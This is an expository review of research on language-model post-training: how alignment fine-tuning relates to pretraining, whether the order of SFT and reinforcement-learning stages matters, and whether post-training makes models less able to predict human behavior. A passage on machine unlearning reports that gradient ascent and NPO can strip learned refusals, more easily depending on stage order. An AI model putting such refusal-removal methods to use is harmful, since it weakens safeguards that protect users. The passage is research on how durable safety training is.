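The argument treats a language model as a text compressor. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store, so training a model to predict a dataset also trains it to compress that dataset. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. To keep the total compressed length of several datasets low, it should favor the largest, because a small saving per token there reduces the total more than a big saving per token on a small dataset.

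Ji and colleagues formalize this by representing a dataset as a branching tree of tokens, which a model can learn only to a certain depth. They then ask what happens to a model of pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$ and alignment data $\mathcal{D}_2$ when a little new data arrives. Under their assumptions, the change in fit to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}_1}) \;\approx\; |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}_2})$$

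Each $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the change in the model's divergence from the corresponding dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

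The theorem describes a model that compresses all the datasets together, but fine-tuning usually leaves the pretraining text out of the loss, so nothing directly rewards the model for continuing to compress it. The proof also assumes a particular statistical form for the data. The theorem suggests that the imbalance between pretraining and alignment matters, but it doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning will move a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

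The experiments are closer to real training. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during an SFT run and collected each one's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later responses, and later checkpoints on earlier responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. In a typical case, Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining, but the earlier responses might just be easier to predict, and some of the gaps are tiny.

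In another experiment, models learned to write positive film reviews and were then fine-tuned on a smaller number of negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed, as the theory predicts for a model that is already close to its pretrained behavior. A similar experiment on safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern. Higher starting scores leave more room to fall, but that wouldn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended lowest.

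The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining. This is compatible with the finding by Harmon and colleagues that larger models forget less of their pretrained knowledge during post-training. A model whose pretraining is harder to change should both keep more of that knowledge and lose its later training more easily.

In the film-review experiment, the new data directly opposed the earlier training, so we can't assume the result holds for fine-tuning on code or summaries. Dataset size can't be the only cause either. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama on one party's opinions and then trained it to reverse them, further fine-tuning moved it back towards its original opinions unusually easily, even though every stage had used the same number of examples. What a model learns first may therefore have a lasting advantage even when it isn't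 trained on more data.

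## Does the order of the stages matter?

If post-training refines a model step by step, there should be a reason for the order of the steps, but developers have not settled on an order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 on problems with checkable answers first and used reward models of human preferences only in the last stage. Later in 2025, a team at NVIDIA trained on human preferences first and checkable problems afterwards. Other developers largely avoid the choice by training for several aims at once in a single stage, or by training specialist models in parallel and then combining them.

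Not every stage of R1's training continued from the previous stage's weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, the second round of SFT started again from the base model, using training examples from the preceding reinforcement learning checkpoint. So a stage can pass on what it achieved as data, even if its weights are discarded.

### One stage after another

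*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) gave a detailed defence of training in sequence. The team applied SFT to Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then five rounds of reinforcement learning: RLHF, checkable instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. One practical motive was that a program can check a maths answer far faster than it can test code, so in mixed training the quick tasks wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let developers choose the best settings for each subject.

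The obvious risk is that each stage erases the one before. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why reinforcement learning should erase little:

- The model trains on its own answers, so old behavior keeps turning up in training as long as it still earns reward. In SFT, earlier examples disappear unless the developer puts them back.
- Training aims at a higher reward, not at matching particular tokens, so it can leave useful knowledge alone.
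- The rewards mostly agree. Less repetition, for example, helps in both chat and mathematics.
- The prompts overlap little between stages, and the order runs from general to specialized, so that general training doesn't overwrite specialized skills.

The first two reasons apply to reinforcement learning in general and resemble the argument of *RL's Razor*. They matter here because the team used no KL penalty. The other two depend on the rewards, prompts and order that these developers chose, so they might not hold elsewhere.

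The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. ArenaHard uses a judge model to compare chat answers with another model's. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest, LiveCodeBench (version 6) tests programming, and SWE-bench consists of real software bugs.

| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
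| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction-following RL | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths RL | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code RL | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair RL | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Once a round of reinforcement learning had trained a skill directly, later rounds lowered its score by at most about three points, which is good evidence that skills persist. But RLHF lowered the model's score by 20 points on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to an overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict constraints. This is consistent with their third reason, since they expect forgetting when rewards conflict on similar prompts.

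The largest gain in programming came from RLHF, which used no programming prompts. It made the model less wordy and repetitive, so more of its reasoning fitted within the length limit. The team had earlier tried training on maths and code before RLHF, but changed the order because maths training that started from an RLHF model began at a higher score and needed far fewer steps. Some of that advantage comes from the higher starting score, so it is only moderate evidence that RLHF makes maths training itself more effective.

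Order seems to matter for some pairs of stages and hardly at all for others. Swapping RLHF and instruction-following training gave "much worse results", though Wang and colleagues don't say how much worse. Starting maths training straight after RLHF, without the instruction-following round in between, made almost no difference.

Instruction-following training also threatened what RLHF had achieved. A program that checks for a summary of under 300 words gives full reward to a badly written one. For the models that always reason in writing, the team therefore changed the reward to

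$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the answer meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the RLHF reward model's score, standardized within the group of answers to the same prompt. An answer that breaks a constraint earns nothing, and among the rest the better-written ones earn more. This stage trains for both aims at once. Where two rewards conflicted, then, even a team committed to separate stages found it useful to combine them.

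### The successor reverses the order

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction-following training first and RLHF later. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. In their new recipe, instruction-following training could still harm chat quality, but RLHF hardly affected instruction following, so it made sense to train instruction following first and repair chat quality with RLHF afterwards.

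Wang and colleagues had suggested that a stronger reward model, perhaps one that writes out its judgments, might prevent the drop in IFEval scores. The second recipe uses a reward model of that kind. Better SFT data and harder tasks may also have contributed, but the new reward model probably helped reverse the best order. If so, the best order depends on the side effects of particular stages, which gives little support to the idea that a model must learn to follow instructions before it can learn what people prefer, or the reverse.

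Even in the new order, scores drifted as the number of tasks grew. Yang and colleagues corrected this partway through with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model rates every token of it. The signal for token $y_t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same reward.

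The teachers were three checkpoints from the team's own training, one each for mathematics, human preferences and the remaining skills. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, saved before any reinforcement learning. Some later training had shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt mathematics, so the team used this earlier checkpoint to recover the skill. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps.

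Distillation also raised the score on ArenaHard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 in 160 steps. This comparison overstates distillation's efficiency because it leaves out the steps spent training the human-preferences teacher with RLHF, but the method clearly works as a repair. The finished model keeps the results of earlier stages partly because its developers deliberately saved old checkpoints and went back to them, not only because each stage built on the one before.

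### Several aims in one stage

When a model trains only on code, the reward doesn't measure damage to its chat answers. If the same stage includes chat prompts, an update that improves code but worsens chat lowers the chat reward, so training discourages such updates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, describes merging reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one stage of reinforcement learning. The aim was to balance performance across subjects and avoid the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

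The report includes no sequential run for comparison, so its reasons rest on experience rather than measurement. Nemotron-Cascade's scores show that training in sequence doesn't always cause much forgetting. Merging the stages doesn't give them a common standard either. DeepSeek used automatic checks for reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge model with a separate scoring guide for each general prompt. It also found that different subjects needed different KL penalties, and that mathematics sometimes did better with none.

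The idea of joint training is older. In 2024 Fernando and colleagues proposed combining SFT and DPO, which most developers ran in sequence. At each step their method picks DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise, so that on average it minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

without the memory cost of computing both losses at once. On Llama 3 8B, this method and a variant that chooses between the two losses adaptively beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by up to 31% in win rate as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Those are best cases. Their proof that sequential training can fall short also concerns DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, and SFT in second place is where one would expect the most overwriting.

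The idealized mathematics of KL-penalized rewards gives no reason to prefer one joint stage to a series of stages. The choice matters because real models share weights across tasks and because training by imitation overwrites what earlier stages taught. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues took a sensible middle course, training the model on science questions, tool use and structured output together and on most other subjects separately. They combined those three because the answers took similar time to check and training on one didn't harm the others.

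### Specialists trained in parallel

DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training began before its merged stage. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from the same base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. A model trained on these examples scored slightly below the specialists, and the merged stage closed the gap.

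*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a process that ends by combining expert models. A separate expert for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following, goes through SFT and then GRPO with its own rewards. A single student then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses a similar plan, but its student starts as a merge of several SFT models, made by combining their weights.

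DeepSeek-V4 trains mathematics and coding in parallel, so neither skill can build on the other within post-training. It was still among the strongest open models when it appeared, which shows that developers can build a very capable assistant without putting the subjects in order. Its new architecture and data may also have contributed to its success, so we can't conclude that parallel training works better than a sequence.

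Some order remains, because each expert still goes through SFT before reinforcement learning. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains that the experts must also descend from the same model if developers are to merge their weights. It describes five specialists for tasks that combine text and images. Three trained only on their own subject, while the other two began with SFT on several subjects and were the strongest overall. This is only weak evidence that broad training should come before narrow training, because there were so few models and each had a different subject.

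### What makes a good start for reinforcement learning?

Most of these recipes change many things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of order. In narrower tests, Olmo 3's developers got their best average score by running DPO before RLVR, and Liu and colleagues found that the order of DPO and GRPO affected how much of an old opinion remained. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, September 2026) adds on-policy distillation (OPD) and varies one stage at a time.

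Their main student was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. They trained some copies of the student with SFT on the teacher's correct solutions and others with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The two groups then had similar accuracy on seven tests of mathematics and science, with the SFT copies slightly ahead. After 260 steps of the same RLVR, the SFT copies scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, while the distilled copies scored between 38.5% and 43.1% and were still improving.

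This is some of the clearest evidence of dependence so far, because the later stage was the same and the starting scores were close. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares a model better because it trains the model on its own answers, as RLVR does. The variety of the model's answers doesn't explain the difference, since the two groups overlapped in that respect.

SFT may not have helped RLVR here at all. In another part of the study, the same base model reached 38.5% with RLVR alone, higher than any of the copies that had SFT first. The comparison is imperfect because the training data differed, but it is a reason not to assume that SFT is always the right first step.

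The study also measured how preparation affects distillation itself.

| Preparation | Student's accuracy after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2 |
| RLVR for the student | 28.4 |
| Brief SFT for the student | 35.3 |
| RLVR for the teacher | 42.2 |
| Brief SFT for the student, RLVR for the teacher | 43.8 |

RLVR had raised the student from 18.9% to 38.5%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%, erasing about half of the gain and leaving the student slightly below one distilled without preparation. During this decline, the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's, so the distillation was succeeding by its own measure, which is resemblance to the teacher rather than correct answers. A small model can presumably copy much of a larger one's manner of reasoning without being able to reason as well.

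So a stage can improve a model while making the next stage less effective. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a stage partly by the "learning interface" it leaves, meaning how well the model can learn from the next stage. Their evidence comes mainly from one pair of models and covers only mathematics and science. It is an open question whether the effectiveness of safety training also depends on the stage before it.

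### The same four stages in different orders

The most direct test of order concerns safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) gave copies of the same base model the same training in different orders, then trained all the copies further in the same way. They were studying machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch.

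Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, of between about 1 and 14 billion parameters, in four SFT stages: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, grade-school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, while the safety stage came first, second, third or last in different copies of each model. They then used three methods to make every copy's refusals less likely. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the SFT updates. Negative preference optimization (NPO) resembles the part of DPO that makes rejected answers less likely, and its updates shrink as an answer's probability falls. The third method is a variant of NPO without a reference model.

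The table shows how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell in Llama 3.1 8B. A fall of 0.69 corresponds to halving the probability.

| Position of safety stage | Fall with gradient ascent | Fall with NPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. The side effects of unlearning also depended on the order of the stages. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 points from one order to another.

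One possible reason is that just after safety training, a model assigns its refusals a probability close to one, which makes the gradient small. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the Llama models, Yu and colleagues found pairs of copies that began unlearning with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

Their theorem shows how a small difference can grow. It concerns linear regression with more weights than data points, in which two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it is

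$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ depends on the step size and the data to be forgotten. In any direction that affects predictions on those data, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than one. With a factor of 1.1, the difference is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

That growth comes from running training backwards. In ordinary SFT on the same data, the plus sign becomes a minus, so the factor would be 0.9 and only about half a percent of the difference would remain after 50 steps. So the theorem doesn't imply that differences caused by order grow under all later training. The NPO results are more relevant to normal post-training, since DPO and GRPO also lower the probability of bad answers, but Yu and colleagues leave open whether recency matters in the same way there.

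A smaller experiment suggests that order can also change what a model forgets. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded harmful replies. They tried all six possible orders, each time then training the model against one of the harmful wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but both harmful replies became less likely in the other two.

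These results don't contradict the idealized case in which stages add up in any order, because that case concerns KL-penalized rewards and these stages were SFT. They do show that the effects of real stages don't simply add up regardless of order. Two developers could truthfully publish the same list of stages, datasets and training lengths, and even similar scores, yet a customer who trained both models further could weaken one model's refusals far more than the other's.

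## Does each stage bring the model closer to how people behave?

Most of the evidence so far measures how well models do what people want from an assistant, such as following instructions, giving preferred responses or acting on acceptable values. Meeting human expectations could also mean predicting what people would say and do. A training stage that makes a model a better assistant can also make it worse at predicting human behavior.

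Suppose Ann and Ben take turns proposing how to divide $100, and the money loses a tenth of its value each round. Ann has just offered Ben $20. It would be good advice to tell Ben to propose an even split, because Ann will probably accept it and further delay would lose them both money. But Ben feels insulted and may offer Ann only $20 in return. In that case, a model that predicted an even split would be wrong about Ben's behavior, even though an even split was good advice.

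A descriptive account covers what people actually do, and a normative account covers what they should do. Pretraining has a descriptive target, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in text written mostly by people, including their mistakes and spite. Preference optimization has a normative target, because it rewards the replies that raters approve of.

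The reweighting formula for KL-penalized training shows how the second target can make predictions less accurate. Suppose half of all people reject an offer of $20, and the base model correctly gives rejection a probability of 50%. If the reward for rejecting is one point lower than for accepting, and $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model gives rejection a probability of only 12%, even though half of people still reject the offer.

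### Predicting players in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The prompt gave the rules and the game so far, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". They then calculated how well these probabilities correlated with the players' decisions.

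The researchers left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to valid decisions or both models predicted people poorly. The table counts which model in each remaining pair had the higher correlation. It also includes two simpler kinds of decision that they used for comparison.

| Decision | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a share of a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
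| Buying from a seller who may lie about quality | 32 | 4 |
| Accepting a price in a negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| Similar two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, since they reuse the same human decisions and many closely related models. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, and the gaps were often large. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest.

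The result held when both groups of models received the same prompt format. The main comparison had given base models plain text and post-trained models their usual chat format, and this difference could have explained the result. When both received plain text, base models won five times as often as post-trained models. The ratio was slightly higher when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained to use.

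Post-trained models did better when there was no history to react to. Even in the bargaining games, they won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onward. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, they should have done worse throughout.

A better explanation is that people follow textbook game theory more closely when they play a game only once. Shapira and colleagues compared choices in the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. Post-training therefore moved predictions towards the equilibrium, which people roughly followed in these games. In longer games, people also retaliate, return favors and remember who lied to them. Textbooks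 discuss one-shot games at length, which may have given post-trained models a further advantage in those games.

The players' opponents were language models, though the players did not know this for certain. The study also compares models only from before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage made the predictions worse.

### A wider range of experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect in a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant said that "seaplane" wasn't. A good model of people has to give that mistake some probability, even though a good assistant shouldn't make it.

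Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses worse than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The largest gaps were in experiments on language and reasoning. People reason with shortcuts and biases, and training a model to give correct answers plausibly removes some of these from the model.

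The gap for instruction-tuned models also grew across Qwen generations, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. The generations differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this trend which change in post-training is responsible.

Further training can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Whether post-training makes a model more or less human-like therefore depends on what it rewards.

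### Judgments of similarity

On one measure, post-training brings models closer to people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 77 models answered questions such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model made 35,000 of these judgments about 128 objects. The researchers turned the judgments into a map with 30 dimensions, where similar objects lie close together, and compared it with a map based on human judgments. After rotating, scaling and shifting the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, they calculated

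$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distance left between the maps}}{\text{total squared variation in the human map}}$$

A value of 1 means the maps match perfectly. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match, ahead of every measure of model size, and it also predicted a better match for words describing emotions.

A smaller case study by Studdiford and colleagues followed OLMo, Instella and Llama models through post-training. SFT and DPO both improved the match with people, while RLVR had less effect. The researchers had few checkpoints and describe this pattern as only a qualitative observation.

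Some of the improvement may come from following the request better. A base model that doesn't reliably choose one of two objects when asked will produce a noisy map, even if it has learned which objects people consider similar. fastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, matched people notably well without any instruction tuning. Ordinary text evidently contains much of this information, and SFT may mainly help a model express it.

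### Risky choices in Olmo 3

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a guaranteed 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so anyone who wants the highest expected payoff should take it. The researchers also presented each choice as a pair of possible losses, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs.

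Models trained for mathematical reasoning behaved much like payoff maximizers, while chat models did so less consistently. Neither kind closely resembled people. Among the leading commercial models, the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42.

To compare the stages of Olmo 3, Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of human choice, in which the probability of choosing option $A$ over option $B$ is

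$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

Here $u$ is the value the chooser seems to place on an option, and $k$ is the chooser's decisiveness. At $k = 0$ the choice is a coin flip, and at high $k$ the chooser nearly always takes the option it values more. The table gives $k$, capped at 1,000, for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Chooser | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
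|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 1,000 | 509 | 22 | 11 |
| Think, after DPO | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 824 |
| Think, after RL | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 309 | 130 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 320 | 142 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| Instruct, after RL | 215 | 121 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggest that SFT is the main source of the difference between Think and Instruct. The results for stated odds support this, since the two models already differ widely after SFT and the gap remains after the later stages. Instruct starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its own SFT seems to have undone much of the decisiveness that the Think SFT produced.

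The results for past payoffs fit less well, because DPO made the Think model far more decisive. In the Instruct model, both values of $k$ move towards the human ones at each later stage, and so do the two other fitted parameters, which describe attitudes to risk and to small probabilities. This is weak evidence that DPO and reinforcement learning made the model more human-like, because the formula describes these choices poorly. The study also used only three pairs of gambles, and because it did not include the base model, it can't show whether SFT brought Olmo closer to people or further away.

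### Fewer different answers

People give different answers to the same question. A model that always gives the most popular answer may predict individuals' answers fairly well, but it can't reproduce the range of answers in a group.

One measure of variety is the branching factor, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe as the effective number of plausible next tokens. For a response of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, it is

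$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model that chooses evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4. If it gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the branching factor falls to 1.18. Post-trained models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of a response.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured how the branching factor changed at each stage on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it fell 42.3% in SFT and 20.5% in DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell 14.9% in SFT and 25.6% in DPO, so the stage with the largest drop can differ even within one model family.

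In a separate set of public checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it to 2.17. The first drop reduces the number of likely versions of a 20-token passage by a factor of about 50,000. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's latest answers preserved more variety than a single round on fixed data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in meaning instead. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and calculated how much the answers differed. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

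| Path | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models end up with similar variety in their answers, but they lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Two teacher models wrote the Think model's SFT answers, while the Instruct model's came from more sources. The Think model's SFT cut variety to 38% of the base model's level, and the Instruct model's own round of SFT then raised it to 62%. SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it.

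Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it was variety among wrong answers. On a programming test, only 38% of the loss was in variety among correct answers. On IFEval, where many responses can satisfy the same instruction, the figure was 83%. The tradeoff is harder for stories. A judge model chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

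### Was the sameness there all along?

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that models learn to give similar answers in pretraining and that SFT only brings this out. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 responses from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The responses were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. This seems to conflict with the 23-point loss that Karouzos and colleagues found when the Olmo 3 Instruct model went through DPO. But Fortier and colleagues used prompts already known to produce similar answers, which left later stages less variety to remove.

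They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five topics in the test, yet for most of those topics the model came to use one image more often than any other. Adding one example that used the model's most common image for a topic made that image appear in 48% to 92% of its metaphors. When the added example instead compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river.

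Prompting alone could also produce the sameness. The base model gave varied images when simply asked for a metaphor about time, but when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", it used a river 87% of the time. Yang and colleagues similarly found that a few words from a small chat model lowered a large base model's branching factor. So a base model's usually varied output can become repetitive when the context suggests a helpful assistant, much as the persona selection model would predict.

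Fortier and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Repeating the sandwich example five to seven times was enough to teach it, and real SFT datasets contain millions of examples. The favorite image also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished one. Pretraining seems to supply several likely favorites, and post-training can affect which of them the finished model produces most often.

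### A price or a failure?

We should expect much of this loss from training an assistant. Someone who asks for the sum of two numbers doesn't need the range of mistakes that people make. And if most people would reject an offer that they should accept, a model asked only "accept or reject?" can't both match people and give the best advice with one set of probabilities.

But users can say in the prompt whether they want the normative answer or a prediction of what people would do. When they ask for the prediction, a worse one starts to look like a failure. Shapira and colleagues tried a version of the bargaining and negotiation prompts that told the model to predict what a human would do, and base models still won 105 comparisons to 3. Post-trained models are meant to follow instructions, so they should have dropped the normative answer and made the better prediction. The test measured the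 models' probabilities without letting them reason first, so post-trained models might do better in ordinary use.

Bad predictions can also lead to bad advice. Whether Ben should propose an even split depends on what Ann will accept, and an assistant that predicts that everyone will be reasonable will misjudge opponents who aren't. Lost variety also hurts a user who wants twenty ideas for a story, or who asks what different people think about a contested question. Centaur shows that training can improve predictions of people, but it isn't a general assistant, so it doesn't show that one model can be good at both predicting people and assisting them.

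These results make it hard to find one aim that all the stages share. If the aim is for the model to behave as people do, pretraining trains for it more directly than preference optimization does, and the finished assistant is often further from it than the base model was. If the aim is to give people what they want from an assistant, worse predictions of human behavior are a flaw in post-training only when they make the assistant less useful. The second aim is reasonable, but choosing it means giving up the broader claim that each stage makes the model more human-like.

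## Are base, instruct and chat models separate products?

A base model can be the better choice for predicting people, and an assistant the better choice for advising them. Supporters of the separate-products view treat differences like this as evidence against the whole idea of a staircase. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Base, instruct and chat models have different users and uses.
2. People judge each kind of model by its own standard.
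3. Developers can skip stages, or branch off partway through them.
4. So no single scale ranks the models, and post-training makes several products instead of improving one.

The three premises are all at least partly true, but they don't establish the conclusion. A model can have customers of its own and still be a step towards another model.

### How OpenAI's product lines came together

OpenAI released two finished models in the same week of 2022, first text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model for developers, and then ChatGPT, for the public. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model, whereas its predecessor relied on SFT. So the instruct models advanced roughly in stages, but ChatGPT is harder to place as the next stage. OpenAI trained it by the same methods as InstructGPT, with "slight differences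 in the data collection setup", and at first let the public use it for free. In the launch post, OpenAI didn't name the GPT-3.5 model that training started from, so ChatGPT's exact relation to text-davinci-003 is unclear.

OpenAI still treated base, instruct and chat models as separate lines in July 2023, when it announced the retirement of its older models. *GPT-4 API general availability* lists two new base models as replacements for four GPT-3 base models. Eight older instruct models were replaced by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI trained much like text-davinci-003. OpenAI could have moved everyone to chat models at once if it had thought they were simply better versions of the others, so the separate replacements are good evidence that the three kinds of model had different uses at the time.

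However, most customers had already moved to the chat interface, which accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through OpenAI's API (the paid service that lets developers build the models into their own software). OpenAI expected chat models to cover every use eventually, but listed a few gaps it still had to close. These included "chattiness", which is a fault in a model that labels documents but may be welcome in a companion.

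In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled both newer base models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown a year later. *Deprecations* gives declining usage as a reason and recommends the same two small GPT-5-family models as replacements for all three. Three product lines had become one in about three years, which suggests that an assistant can now do most of what customers wanted from the other models, though maintaining fewer models also saves the company money.

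### What base models are still for

Some users are worse off when a base model is no longer available. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of a text and compared the continuation with what the author wrote next. Base models continued the text. Instruction-tuned models tended to treat the passage as a task and summarize it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue in the same style.

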